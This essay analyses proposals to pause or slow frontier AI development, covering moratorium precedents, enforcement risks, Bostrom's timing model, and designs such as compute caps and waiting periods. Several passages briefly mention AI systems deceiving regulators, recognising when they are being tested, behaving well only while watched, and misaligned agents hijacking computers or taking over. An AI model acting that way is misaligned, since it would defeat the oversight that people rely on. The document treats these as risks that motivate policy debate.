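In the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett (a different person from MIRI's Peter Barnett) argued that a pause might not end, unlike the delays considered so far. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten extra years under rules with no fixed end date. He defined advanced AI as systems that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but he thought an indefinite one would probably do net harm, because each extra year of safety research would bring a smaller benefit while the downsides of keeping the pause in force would grow.

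Barnett described three ways a temporary slowdown could become permanent. Governments could ban advanced AI. They could keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident became part of a plan to close every reactor. Or they could set safety rules so strict that they amounted to a ban. Barnett compared such rules to those on American nuclear power, where capacity has barely grown since 1990 although building a plant remains legal.

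He expected the pause to be extended by default, because nobody can prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. If the law demanded proof, companies might fail to provide it for decades. People with other aims, such as protecting jobs, might also want to keep the pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds a psychological reason. Officials might postpone the launch each time its date arrived, as a swimmer at the edge of cold water keeps deciding to get in a little later. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless one dominant country or an international body controlled the timing.

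An indefinite pause in Barnett's sense need not be permanent, since it could end after 15 years. Scher and colleagues want a halt at least that long if necessary. Their draft agreement has no expiry date, and they think it might have to last for decades. A critic of their plan has to show that the halt would outlast the danger, or that enforcing it would do too much harm in the meantime.

### Moratoriums that ended and moratoriums that lasted

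Barnett compared moratoriums that were soon lifted with others that became lasting bans. The main cases, with Germany's added, are these:

| Moratorium | What it stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | some experiments that combine genes from different organisms | scientists resumed most work under guidelines |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | new American funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous | funding resumed in 2017 with case-by-case review; a new halt in 2025 |
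| Nuclear tests, 1958 | test explosions by the three nuclear powers | collapse in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| Human cloning and inherited gene editing | attempts to create cloned or gene-edited babies | bans remain in many countries |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | the oldest reactors | the last reactors closed in 2023 |

Some of these cases don't fit clearly into either group. Barnett counted the nuclear test moratorium among the lasting ones, but the Soviet Union broke it in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground testing, so both countries kept developing weapons. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended quickly, but as Scher and colleagues note, the guidelines still prohibited a few especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. An AI pause could end the same way, with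 most work allowed again but the most dangerous kinds still banned.

Bans seem to last when countries give up little by keeping them. Few people badly want to clone a human being, so governments face little pressure to allow it. Recombinant DNA promised a great deal to science and medicine, as AI does. Germany's nuclear ban is better evidence for Barnett, because it lasted even though nuclear power was valuable. But Germany had other sources of electricity, and no rival gained a military advantage from its decision. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute for it, and a rival might gain a military advantage.

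The recombinant DNA case also weakens the argument about proof. Scientists resumed that work without proving it safe, by matching containment to the expected danger. An AI law could likewise set a standard short of proof, though a laboratory can contain a microbe more reliably than testers can detect a model that behaves well only while they are watching. These cases are few and selected, and none bound every major power on a technology this valuable, so they cannot support a figure such as 10% or 50% for the chance that a slowdown becomes permanent. They do show that a slowdown could become permanent or collapse.

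### Ending too suddenly, or never

Critics who fear a compute overhang expect a pause to end abruptly. Barnett fears that it will not end at all. One person can hold both views, in the way that someone planning a journey can worry about arriving too early and about arriving too late. For any given pause,

*P*(sudden end) + *P*(orderly end) + *P*(no end) = 1.

A pause can't both end suddenly and become permanent, so a critic who gives a sudden end a 70% chance can give permanence at most 30%, and must weight the harm from each outcome by its probability. Adding up both harms as if each were likely would overstate the case against a pause. Strong foreign competition and large profits make a pause more likely to collapse and less likely to become permanent, while tight worldwide enforcement has the opposite effect.

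A pause that lasted 20 years and then collapsed would combine the two fears, because it would impose two decades of enforcement and still release a very large overhang. Barnett pointed out that governments expecting a jump in capabilities might keep extending the pause to avoid it, and each extension would make the eventual jump larger. This is a serious objection to a long pause that lets chips accumulate, but a much weaker one to a pause that lasts a few months or also limits chip production.

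Defenders of a pause can reply that the law should specify how the pause ends. If the law has an expiry date, the pause ends unless legislators vote to extend it. But companies would also know when to have their chips ready, and legislators could renew the law repeatedly. The law could instead make resumption depend on evidence that certain conditions have been met, but companies may never satisfy conditions that are vague or extreme. Bostrom thinks safety standards could in theory work better than an outright ban, but that officials would struggle to define sensible ones precisely enough.

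Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for resuming frontier training, but leave the details open: years of success in solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Countries in the agreement would hold a review conference every three years, but the agreement would continue unless they changed it. Any amendment would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a return to frontier training. This rule protects the pause from short-term pressure, as intended, but also makes the pause harder to end when it is no longer needed.

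A single country would also find it difficult to leave the agreement. It could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other countries could still use force against it later if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

### Could enforcement lead to tyranny?

Barnett's argument about tyranny begins by comparing an AI pause to efforts to eliminate tax havens. Governments share a strong interest in eliminating them but have failed, because a country with low taxes attracts so much money. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more, so he doubted that independent states could maintain a pause for more than a few decades without something close to a world government.

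Such a government would have to monitor more people as computing became cheaper. Barnett thought developers might eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $60,000 after ten years and $4,000 after twenty. He illustrated where this might lead with a scenario from Bostrom's earlier work, in which everyone must wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officials watch anyone who behaves suspiciously. He added that the distrust such a regime created could outlast the pause, just as four decades of communist rule still affect how eastern Germans vote.

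Belrose shared this fear of permanent tyranny. Barnett was not certain that a pause would require a police state, and he agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. But in 2023 he found the arguments for catastrophe abstract and unsupported by the behaviour of real systems. The Hugging Face attack has since provided some evidence of the kind he thought was missing, though it does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

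Stein-Perlman replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting such surveillance. Barnett thought his argument still counted against an indefinite pause, because the pause would be either unworkable or oppressive. But these outcomes affect the claim of net harm differently, since an unworkable pause reduces the intended benefit *B* and a tyranny adds to the harm *C*. Barnett also pointed out that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. That shows that governments can impose harsh control on their own citizens, but not that rival governments would give a common authority the same power over themselves.

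The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would start with far narrower powers. Inspectors would leave ordinary computers alone, national agencies would enforce the rules at home, and no country would have to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year. Tracking researchers is more intrusive, but the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably just hundreds are critical to frontier development. Tracking would be a heavy burden on those people, but it would be very different from watching the whole population.

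Nuclear inspection is the usual precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and international inspectors have visited nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government. But the treaty was also temporary at first, with a term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. The world has survived these failures so far, but Scher and colleagues believe that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. A body with that aim would have more reason than nuclear inspectors to keep asking for new powers.

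How long the agreement's powers could stay narrow depends on how well its research ban works. If methods still became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about one within two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Limiting inspections to large sites therefore answers the fear of tyranny well for a pause of a few years, but much less reliably for a pause of several decades.

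They also argue that a race is more likely to lead to tyranny than their agreement is. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that people could control the AI, and the main argument for the agreement is that they could not. The more confident someone is that a race would end in extinction, the less the risk of human tyranny adds to the case for a halt.

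### Could enforcement lead to war?

The best-known proposal for enforcing a halt with military force is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for a worldwide limit on training compute, including for militaries, that would fall as algorithms improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

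Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that the theorist was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his proposal would cause a nuclear war. Some readers defended the proposal as a treaty with real penalties. One reader replied that it went much further than a treaty because it threatened countries that had never signed.

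The disagreement depends largely on how dangerous AI is. Suppose enforcing a halt would cut the chance of human extinction from AI from 10% to 5%, but add a one-percentage-point chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. The lower risk of extinction would reduce the expected share of people killed by five percentage points, and the added risk of war would raise it by half a point. If the chance of extinction was only 1% and the halt cut it to 0.5%, the two effects would cancel out. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations would accept more risk of war, because humanity could eventually recover from the war but not from extinction.

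Scher and colleagues turned the idea into a formal procedure. Except in emergencies, countries would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, but would have to state publicly what would make them stop, and could not annex territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each attack afterwards. Clear rules could prevent some misunderstandings between members, but the country under attack might be outside the agreement and so would not have promised not to retaliate.

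The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which did acquire them, faced sanctions instead. These cases suggest that states will use force against a weaker country's forbidden programme, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if China or the United States were the violator. A war between those two is the greater danger, and it could start merely because one wrongly believed the other was cheating.

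An unrestricted race carries a risk of war too. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence might attack before the rival built it. A workable agreement could reduce that fear, but one with weak inspections might leave it in place and add a list of approved military responses.

### What people would lose by waiting

A long pause would also postpone the benefits of advanced AI, including any help against other dangers. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die.

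His calculation considers only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching it now gives a longer expected life than never launching it when

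(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so his model of when to launch is more useful. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile until that risk has fallen to

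(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Below that level, more people would die during further waiting than the extra safety would be expected to save. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

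Waiting loses lives for almost no gain if safety work achieves little, and a short wait is enough if it succeeds quickly. Bostrom finds that longer waits are best when he gives less weight to distant years of life. In versions of his model where safety research speeds up once a nearly finished system exists, he mostly favours a pause of months or a few years at that stage. His results therefore count against an indefinite pause but do not rule out a brief one.

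They also leave out future generations. In a note to the online version of the paper, Bostrom says he had planned a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk to humanity's survival but set it aside. For someone whose main concern is survival, the danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best choice is to launch at once. If the aim is survival, and superintelligence would remove other dangers that have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the best choice is to wait about 22 years. If that chance is 1%, the best wait is about 16 months.

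Nobody knows the true figures, but the comparison shows that the objection is strong once the risk from AI has almost stopped falling, because any steady danger from other sources then makes further waiting harmful. A permanent pause would therefore be a grave mistake if superintelligence could ever be made safe enough. The same reasoning is a weak argument against a pause of a few years while safety research is still making rapid progress, unless the other dangers are very large.

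A pause would preserve some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and build new systems for specific purposes, such as self-driving cars and possibly vaccine design. But Bostrom warns that a pause would extend the time people face the dangers of existing AI without stronger AI that could reduce them.

For pandemics, however, stronger AI could raise the danger before it lowers it. Once released, it could immediately help someone design a pathogen, whereas a new medicine needs clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. Bostrom himself thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AI reaches human level, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

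## Which forms and timings of slowdown add the least risk?

A slowdown can limit training, research, the internal use of a new model, or its release. It can apply to one company or most of the world. A worldwide halt could lead to decades of intrusive enforcement, which is hardly a risk with a six-week delay at one company. Most of the other dangers also depend on what a limit covers, who has to obey it and when it starts.

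### Six designs

In a short voluntary pause, a company stops some of its work for a few weeks, usually to repair a fault or improve security. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. On 30 November, it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

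A compute cap limits each training run but lets a company run as many smaller experiments as its chips allow. A research compute cap also covers the compute used by those experiments and by the AI agents that carry them out. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates that a takeoff with a tenth of the research compute would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to eight. Under the square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*, it would be only 3.2 times slower, so how tight the cap would have to be for a given slowdown is uncertain.

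A waiting period delays a company's use of a new model to build its successor, but the company can still sell the model. A release delay postpones the sale and still allows that internal use. Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated, according to Tech Trenches, that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

An international halt stops frontier training in all the major countries, with inspections to catch cheating. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more pessimistic about international restraint than about domestic regulation, but adds that governments have considerable leverage because frontier AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. Semafor's *View* compares the AI Futures Project's Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.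 But it argues that existing models could support years of innovation and growth if development stopped today, which would mean that a halt would sacrifice less than it seems to.

| Design | Danger it mainly lowers | Danger it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
| Short voluntary pause | A known fault reappearing in the next model, because staff have time to repair it | A lost lead, because rivals keep working |
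| Compute cap | Loss of control over much larger models, because nobody may train them | A sudden jump, because chips and methods accumulate until larger runs resume |
| Research compute cap | Runaway automated research, because AI researchers and their experiments share a limited supply of chips | A lost lead, because rivals outside the rule keep experimenting |
| Waiting period | Secret internal progress, because the public can get a model before it helps build the next one | Stalled safety research, if the wait applies to safety work too |
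| Release delay | Misuse and distillation, because outsiders cannot use the model | Secret internal progress, because the company can build a successor in the meantime |
| International halt | A lost lead, because the main rivals stop too | Secret state projects and lasting controls, because cheating pays more and enforcement may have to continue for decades |

The size of each danger also depends on how long a limit lasts and on its legal basis. A cap imposed by an executive order, which the next president can cancel, is more likely to end suddenly than one in a law with broad public support.

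The risk that companies rush ahead before a slowdown starts depends more on how much notice they get than on the slowdown's design. The risk that it entrenches established companies depends more on who has to pay for licences and audits.

A longer research compute cap doesn't lead to a proportionally larger jump in research compute when it ends, an advantage over a fixed compute cap that the table doesn't show. Suppose a rule cuts a company's capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 10%. When the rule ends, the company can return to 64%, which is 6.4 times as much. That factor stays the same however long the rule lasts, because the permitted 10% grows with the company's stock of chips. Under a fixed compute cap, the gap between available and permitted compute widens every year. But the research cap slows research less and less, since the permitted amount keeps rising.

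*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes combining a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below that cap, and a cap on single training runs to guard against evasion. The hard cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually as AI becomes more capable. A progressive tax would fall most heavily on the largest developers, so it should protect them from competition less than a flat licence fee would.

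### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the American government to slow American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The second replaces the pause with two minimums, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The third is the nine-month waiting period, and the fourth sets a maximum level of risk for each company.

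The group recommends the second or third option. According to its modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the compute shares while AI is less capable, but slower progress later, when the group thinks extra time is more valuable. This makes sense because a nine-month-old model is almost as good as the newest one when progress is slow, but much worse when progress is fast. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect to lose little by accepting the rule.

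Under the fourth option, outside assessors with access to each company would estimate the risk from its operations over a coming period. In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which careful regulation could reduce to about 40% without letting China overtake. The group calculates that, with three frontier companies, each could be allowed an average risk of roughly 1% a month, which would bring their combined risk to 40% after about 17 months.

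The group calls this limit of 1% a month enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and the group's limit is about 14,000 times as high per hour. But the limit is meant to reflect what the United States could achieve alone, and the group thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to reach.

In August the group thought a well-run risk limit would be ideal, because it would reward a company for choosing safer methods as well as for slowing down. It also recognised that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. By December, Lifland was arguing against a risk limit for now and in favour of research compute caps. Amodei has the opposite preference. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he would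 rather prohibit companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until they have suitable safeguards.

Lifland's choice seems safer while risk assessment remains uncertain, because auditors can check how a company divides its chips more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an AI takeover. But a cap on chips slows harmless research as much as dangerous research, and a company can comply with it while running a badly aligned model.

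### Waiting periods of two weeks and three months

Amodei's November outline for legislation included a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. During that period, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work.

Lifland reported on 1 December that the AI Futures Project's model predicts this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer, probably because the rule delays each new generation of models in turn.

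These figures are medians of wide distributions, and the assumptions behind them are generous. One is that the rule starts in January 2027, which would have required Congress to pass it within weeks of Amodei's essay. Another is that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model, while Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. A company could get around his version by making many small upgrades and using each one immediately. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

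Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Alignment, safety and security work can continue. Amodei calls this an experiment that the company may extend. Lifland expects that applying the rule throughout the takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, compared with two or three days for the six-week pretraining delay.

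Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the company follows the rule, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. Embedded evaluators could check both if they had access to records of how staff used the model. The rule is useful partly because it would let evaluators practice these checks before a government had to enforce a longer wait.

### Limits that depend on what AI can do

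OpenAI's statement of 30 November proposed two principles. The first is to set limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, which can change as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

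To locate the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity. UA.News reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A limit on perplexity would also miss some progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model a better agent without making it better at predicting text.

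Pachocki had outlined the idea eight days earlier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he suggested one possible milestone, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. But his proposal did not specify how to measure success or who would verify it. OpenAI's statement also leaves out what governments should do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until a proposal settles these points, it gives careful companies little protection against less careful competitors.

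IFP proposes a conditional slowdown. Governments would identify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The slowdown would begin only if companies crossed a threshold. The government would then give them incentives to move staff and compute into new uses of existing AI, or into safety research and society's defences. Even during the slowdown, automated research might improve AI much faster than today, since IFP mainly wants to prevent jumps like the one Mythos made in hacking from happening every week or day.

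A threshold for slowing down could appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but also notes that Epoch's benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Someone who expects no speedup can accept a threshold because they believe companies will never reach it. The danger is that officials notice the crossing too late, or that the incentives to slow down are too weak to outweigh the advantage of continuing.

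In the meantime, IFP wants governments to choose measures that would be worth having even if the risks turned out to be low, such as better monitoring of AI research and stronger cyber defences. It also says policies should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or set up a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. It warns that a government without such preparations may respond to a crisis with a crude measure such as a ban on data centres.

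### Slow down now, or save the lead?

A country that slows down alone can do so only until its rivals catch up, so it has to choose when to slow down. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the main positions in the 2023 debate. The simplest was an immediate six-month pause, as in the Future of Life Institute's letter. The organisers could not find anyone to defend it, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

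A "surgical pause" would come just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. It would last almost as long as the pausing side's lead over its rivals. Alexander wrote that if the West were two years ahead of China, the right length would seem to be 1.9999 years. The problem, he pointed out, is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is.

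A "regulatory pause" would last until governments had an agency to test frontier models. Alexander thought such an agency would probably be too cautious, which is a serious drawback if AI's main danger is spam but may be acceptable if AI could kill everyone. The fourth position was a total stop, for people who expect AI to deceive its regulators or to be dangerous even during testing. The finding that OpenAI's Astra could often recognise a test makes that worry more concrete than it was in 2023.

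The AI Futures Project agrees that time is most valuable at the dangerous stage, but it gives reasons to start slowing earlier. The government might change its mind before that stage or recognise it too late. Starting early also sets a precedent and teaches people how to enforce a limit. The group is confident that aggressive slowing would be good once companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

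*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) also argues from the need for practice. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, expects that research alone could take decades to produce mature ways of managing AI risk. He therefore wants companies to adopt rough commitments early, find the flaws and revise them, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should focus less on whether a first version is rigorous and more on how often the company improves it. This argument supports testing moderate limits now more than it supports a long early pause, which would use up much of the lead on a first attempt.

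*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts more weight on the risk of acting too soon. An early pause comes at a time when safety efforts achieve less, and it prevents people from learning when the dangerous period will begin. Pausing and then resuming before that period may even shorten it, for instance if developers enter it with more chips. The essay favors limits that a government can tighten or loosen as it learns, such as a tax or a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

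Whether to slow AI now or save the delay for later depends on how likely the government is to act later. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies can delay by at most 12 months in total. Each month used now lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, and each month used at the dangerous stage lowers it by a full point. Using all 12 months now lowers the risk by 3.6 points. Saving them lowers it by 12 × *q* points on average, where *q* is the chance that the government slows AI at the dangerous stage. Saving is better only if *q* is above 30%.

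If *q* is 25%, saving all twelve months for later gains an expected 3 points, so acting now is better. But suppose the country spends two months on trials now, and the experience raises *q* to 50%. The trials gain 0.6 points and the remaining ten months gain an expected 5, for a total of 5.6. A small early slowdown can therefore be better than using all twelve months now or saving them all, if it makes later action more likely.

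By late 2026 many of the same people thought the dangerous stage was close. Amodei warned in September, as The Indian Express reported, that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In November he described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

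Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a strategy of stopping alone and raising awareness. Mowshowitz disputes his reasoning in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander thinks that a global pause is the best outcome but an unlikely one, and that if it fails, survival may depend on careful people and companies still being at the frontier. They would not be there if they had already stopped. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. They disagree partly about whether a careful company at the frontier can do much good while the race continues. Lifland's plan partly avoids Alexander's objection because its pause would bind all American companies and end if negotiations failed.

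### How likely must a slowdown be to work?

The risks on both sides can be combined in a simple test. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any forecast. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a slowdown, 12% if the slowdown works and 25% if it backfires. If *p* is the chance that it works, the expected risk with a slowdown is

12*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25 − 13*p* percent.

This is below 20% only if *p* is greater than 5/13, or about 38%. A slowdown can therefore be worth trying even if it is more likely to backfire than to work, because success in this example would lower the risk by eight points, while failure would raise it by only five.

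The design of a slowdown affects how much failure would raise the risk, and therefore how likely success must be for the slowdown to be worthwhile. If a government could detect that a slowdown was backfiring and cancel it when the risk had risen only to 21%, a chance of success above 11% would be enough. If failure meant that a long halt collapsed with a huge stock of chips unused, raising the risk to 40%, the chance of success would have to exceed 71%.

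A slowdown may also make no difference, for example because companies evade it from the start. Allowing for that possibility, a slowdown lowers expected risk if eight times its chance of success is greater than five times its chance of backfiring. With a 50% chance of no effect and a 25% chance of each other outcome, the expected risk is 19.25%, so the slowdown still helps slightly even though its chance of working is well below 38%.

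Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of such figures, and urges people to examine the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind claims that only seem precise. That is good advice here, since nobody can measure the 20%, the 12% or the 25% in this test. The test can still help two people who accept the formula find out whether they disagree about how well a slowdown would work, how badly it could fail or how dangerous AI is without one.

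The figure for a slowdown that backfires is especially easy to get wrong because the dangers affect one another. A critic might miss this by estimating separately how much risk would come from a lost lead, a sudden jump, secret projects and so on, and adding the results to 20%. For example, if China overtook the United States during an American pause, Washington would probably end the pause at once and American companies would rush to use their unused chips, so the lost lead would have caused the sudden jump.

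Suppose each of those two dangers has a 40% chance of occurring and would raise the risk by five points on its own. Adding their expected effects gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 4 points. But if the two always occur together, the expected increase depends on their combined effect. It is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points if a hurried race with a large stock of chips raises the risk by 12 points, and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points if it raises the risk by only seven because many of the catastrophes either danger could cause are the same.

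Other dangers partly offset each other. A rush before a pause makes AI more capable sooner, but it also gives safety researchers a stronger model to study during the pause. Limiting chip production reduces the compute overhang but encourages developers to find efficient methods, which secret projects can copy. Tighter inspections make those projects harder to hide but give the inspectors more power. It is therefore better to estimate the total risk in a few complete scenarios, such as a pause that holds and ends in stages or one that collapses after a rival catches up.
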